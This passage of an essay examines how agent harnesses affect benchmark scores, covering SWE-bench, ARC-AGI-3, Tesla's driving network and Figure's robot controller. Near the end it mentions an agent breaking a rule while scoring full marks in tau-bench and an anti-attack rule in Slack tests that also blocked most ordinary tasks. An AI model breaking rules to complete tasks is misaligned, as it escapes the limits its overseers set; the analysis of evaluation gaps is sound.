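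mini-SWE-agent, released in July 2025 by members of the team behind SWE-bench, has almost no such structure. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. The model writes a shell command, the software runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and this continues until the model submits its repair. There are no special tools for searching or editing code.

The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had screened for quality.

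| Date | Model | Harness | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simple agent with a shell and a file editor | 49% |
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless | 50.8% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | mini-SWE-agent | 65% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 74% |

Only the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet results use the same model with different harnesses, and they are less than two points apart. By late 2024, a model that chose its own steps did about as well as one following the fixed procedure. The later gains show that newer models could do well without the procedure, but the effect of removing it can't be separated from the effect of using better models.

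The deleted code had compensated for weak models. It specified where the agent should look and in what order it should work, which is the kind of knowledge Sutton describes. Deleting it did not change the requirements. Hidden tests still checked the repair, and the benchmark still ran each agent in an isolated container. On a programmer's own computer, mini-SWE-agent asks for approval by default before running a command.

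### Doubts about the tests

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that could reject a correct fix. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, because the projects are public and were probably in the training data.

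A model that has memorized a repair needs little help finding the fault, so the small harness may look more adequate on SWE-bench than it would on unfamiliar code. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where the choice of harness still affects scores considerably.

### How far the harness moves a score

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly by running three models in three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, twice for each combination.

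The minimal harness had long-winded tool descriptions, never shortened the conversation and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness fixed all three faults. The full harness also made the model check each step, detected when the model was repeating itself and could return it to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
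| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. If B is the score, M the model and H the harness, the variance of the nine scores splits into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M(mean of B over H) + Var_H(mean of B over M) + interaction

The first part measures how much the models differ on average, and the second measures how much the harnesses differ. The interaction covers cases where a harness suits one model better than another. In this table, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variance and the model for about 3%. The rest is interaction, which here includes chance.

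The study's design favors this result, because Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard and harnesses that differed greatly. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength. The ranking of the models also changed from one harness to another, but some of the gaps were only half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also collected comparisons from other sources, which show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard harness. On a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for software repair and 34% in a general-purpose one.

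Some agents have performed better with less hand-written code. When the software company Vercel cut one agent's tools from 15 to two, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a contest for agents that play unfamiliar games, found that one of the three winning entries in the first round had scored best with all its extra components turned off.

A small harness can therefore work well if its few parts suit the model. The minimal harness of Zhang and colleagues had faults that a careful programmer would avoid, so its low scores are weak evidence about mini-SWE-agent. Zhang and colleagues report that the research group Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent as a common harness for comparing models.

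### What the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup added

The strongest models of late 2026 still depend on the harness in at least one prominent test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced turn-based games without instructions. The agent receives a grid of colored squares and a list of available actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

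Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in an adapted one. The adaptation changed what the model could remember and contained no rules about the games, so the 30-point gap doesn't show that the model still needs hand-written rules.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and replaces earlier material with a summary when the conversation grows too long, a process called compaction. Unless it says otherwise, ARC Prize does not give models code execution or other extra tools. Its benchmarking software still checks that each answer contains an available action in a valid format.

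An earlier OpenAI experiment shows the effect of the missing memory most clearly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to its recent moves and brief notes about them, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. Preserving the reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

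ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. It now publishes both kinds of score. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, did at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
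| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot in the standard setup but hardly at all in the adapted one, where scores were already near the maximum. The first row is the most puzzling, because a model with reasoning set to "none" should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet its score rose by more than 60 points. Perhaps the fuller record of the conversation mattered more than the preserved reasoning. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately, and each score comes from a single run.

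The model mattered even more than the setup. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, a rise of 55 points. Switching GPT-6 Astra to the adapted setup added another 37 points, bringing its score to 99.9%. OpenAI's launch publicity relied on the 99.9% score, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both GPT-6 Astra scores the same day. Comparing 99.9% with July's 7.8% would credit the model with a gain that came partly from the setup.

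The setup can also change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably in the adapted setup, behind GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%.

### Game knowledge supplied by people and by models

Other harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 added knowledge about how to play. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a small example of what Sutton warns about, since the programmers' discoveries about one game did not help with the other.

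More general structure transferred better. In March 2026 an agent that could search its game logs and analyze them with Python scored 50.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way in July, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. Some of that gain came from rerunning games that scored below 80, this time at a higher reasoning setting, and keeping the better result.

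Two months later, in September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% without such a harness, though on a different and somewhat easier set of games. This stronger model apparently did not need the code that had greatly helped another model in July. It used a compact notation it had invented to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next.

Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols, called these notes vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The notes support the idea that explicit records are useful for reasoning. They are also consistent with Sutton's argument, because the model devised the notation itself. They have no equivalent of a Hybrid Code Network's tracking code to keep them accurate.

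When ARC Prize tested the model in a harness that let it run code, the model wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting the patrols' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed. As with ABCAgent's reusable office programs, the system again included code, but the model had written it.

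### Driving code and robot controllers

Companies have also removed large amounts of code from machines that operate around people, but have published much less evidence about the results. Tesla widely released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software to customers in early 2024. The release notes describe a single end-to-end network for driving on city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++.

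The line count describes only the old software, and the notes do not compare the two versions on the same roads, so neither shows that the network drove more safely. Drivers still had to supervise the network.

City driving code has to cover both skills, such as merging, and legal requirements, such as stopping at a red light. If the network replaced all of this code, Tesla removed code that enforced traffic law as well as code that compensated for poor driving. It is unclear from the release notes whether any separate checks remained. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using the system, including some cars that ran red lights. Those reports do not show that the old code would have stopped the cars.

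Hand-written code had also caused traffic violations. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because a programmed feature let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla switched the feature off with a software update. If a network had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs, there would be no such feature to switch off, and its developers would have to retrain it or add a check.

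Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, announced in January 2026 that a learned controller had replaced 109,504 lines of C++. The controller keeps the robot balanced and coordinates its limbs as it walks and handles objects. Figure trained it in simulation and on more than 1,000 hours of human movement data. In the company's demonstration, the robot spent four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher without human help.

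The demonstration shows that the new controller can complete a long household task. Figure gave no success rate over repeated attempts and no comparison with the old controller, so its claim that the new one is better remains unverified. Code for balance and walking is mostly knowledge of how to move, and replacing it with a learned controller fits Sutton's pattern. Code that limits how hard a robot may press against a person is different, and it is unclear from the line count whether Figure removed any.

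### Which kind of code disappeared

Most of the code that these developers removed, or that stronger models no longer needed, had compensated for the models' limited ability. Agentless prescribed an order of work, Figure's old controller specified how the robot should move, and the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses helped models organize what they had observed. The scripts that remained in OpenAI Five also compensated for limited ability. Tesla's driving code is the most likely exception.

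The evidence about harnesses has the same limit. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists permission boundaries, tools and memory among the parts of a harness. Zhang and colleagues want developers to disclose what an agent may do without human approval. But the harness comparisons they collected all measure success at tasks, and none isolates the effect of permissions.

An agent can break a rule and still earn full marks, as in τ-bench, so a score for repaired bugs or completed games cannot show whether it is safe to remove a check that enforces a rule. A test would need to run the same strong model with and without the check and count violations as well as successes.

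Developers who judge a harness by its score alone may have a reason to remove such checks. In Slack tests by Yu and colleagues, the rule that stopped every attack also kept the agent from completing most ordinary tasks. Deleting that rule would look like a large improvement on a benchmark without attacks.
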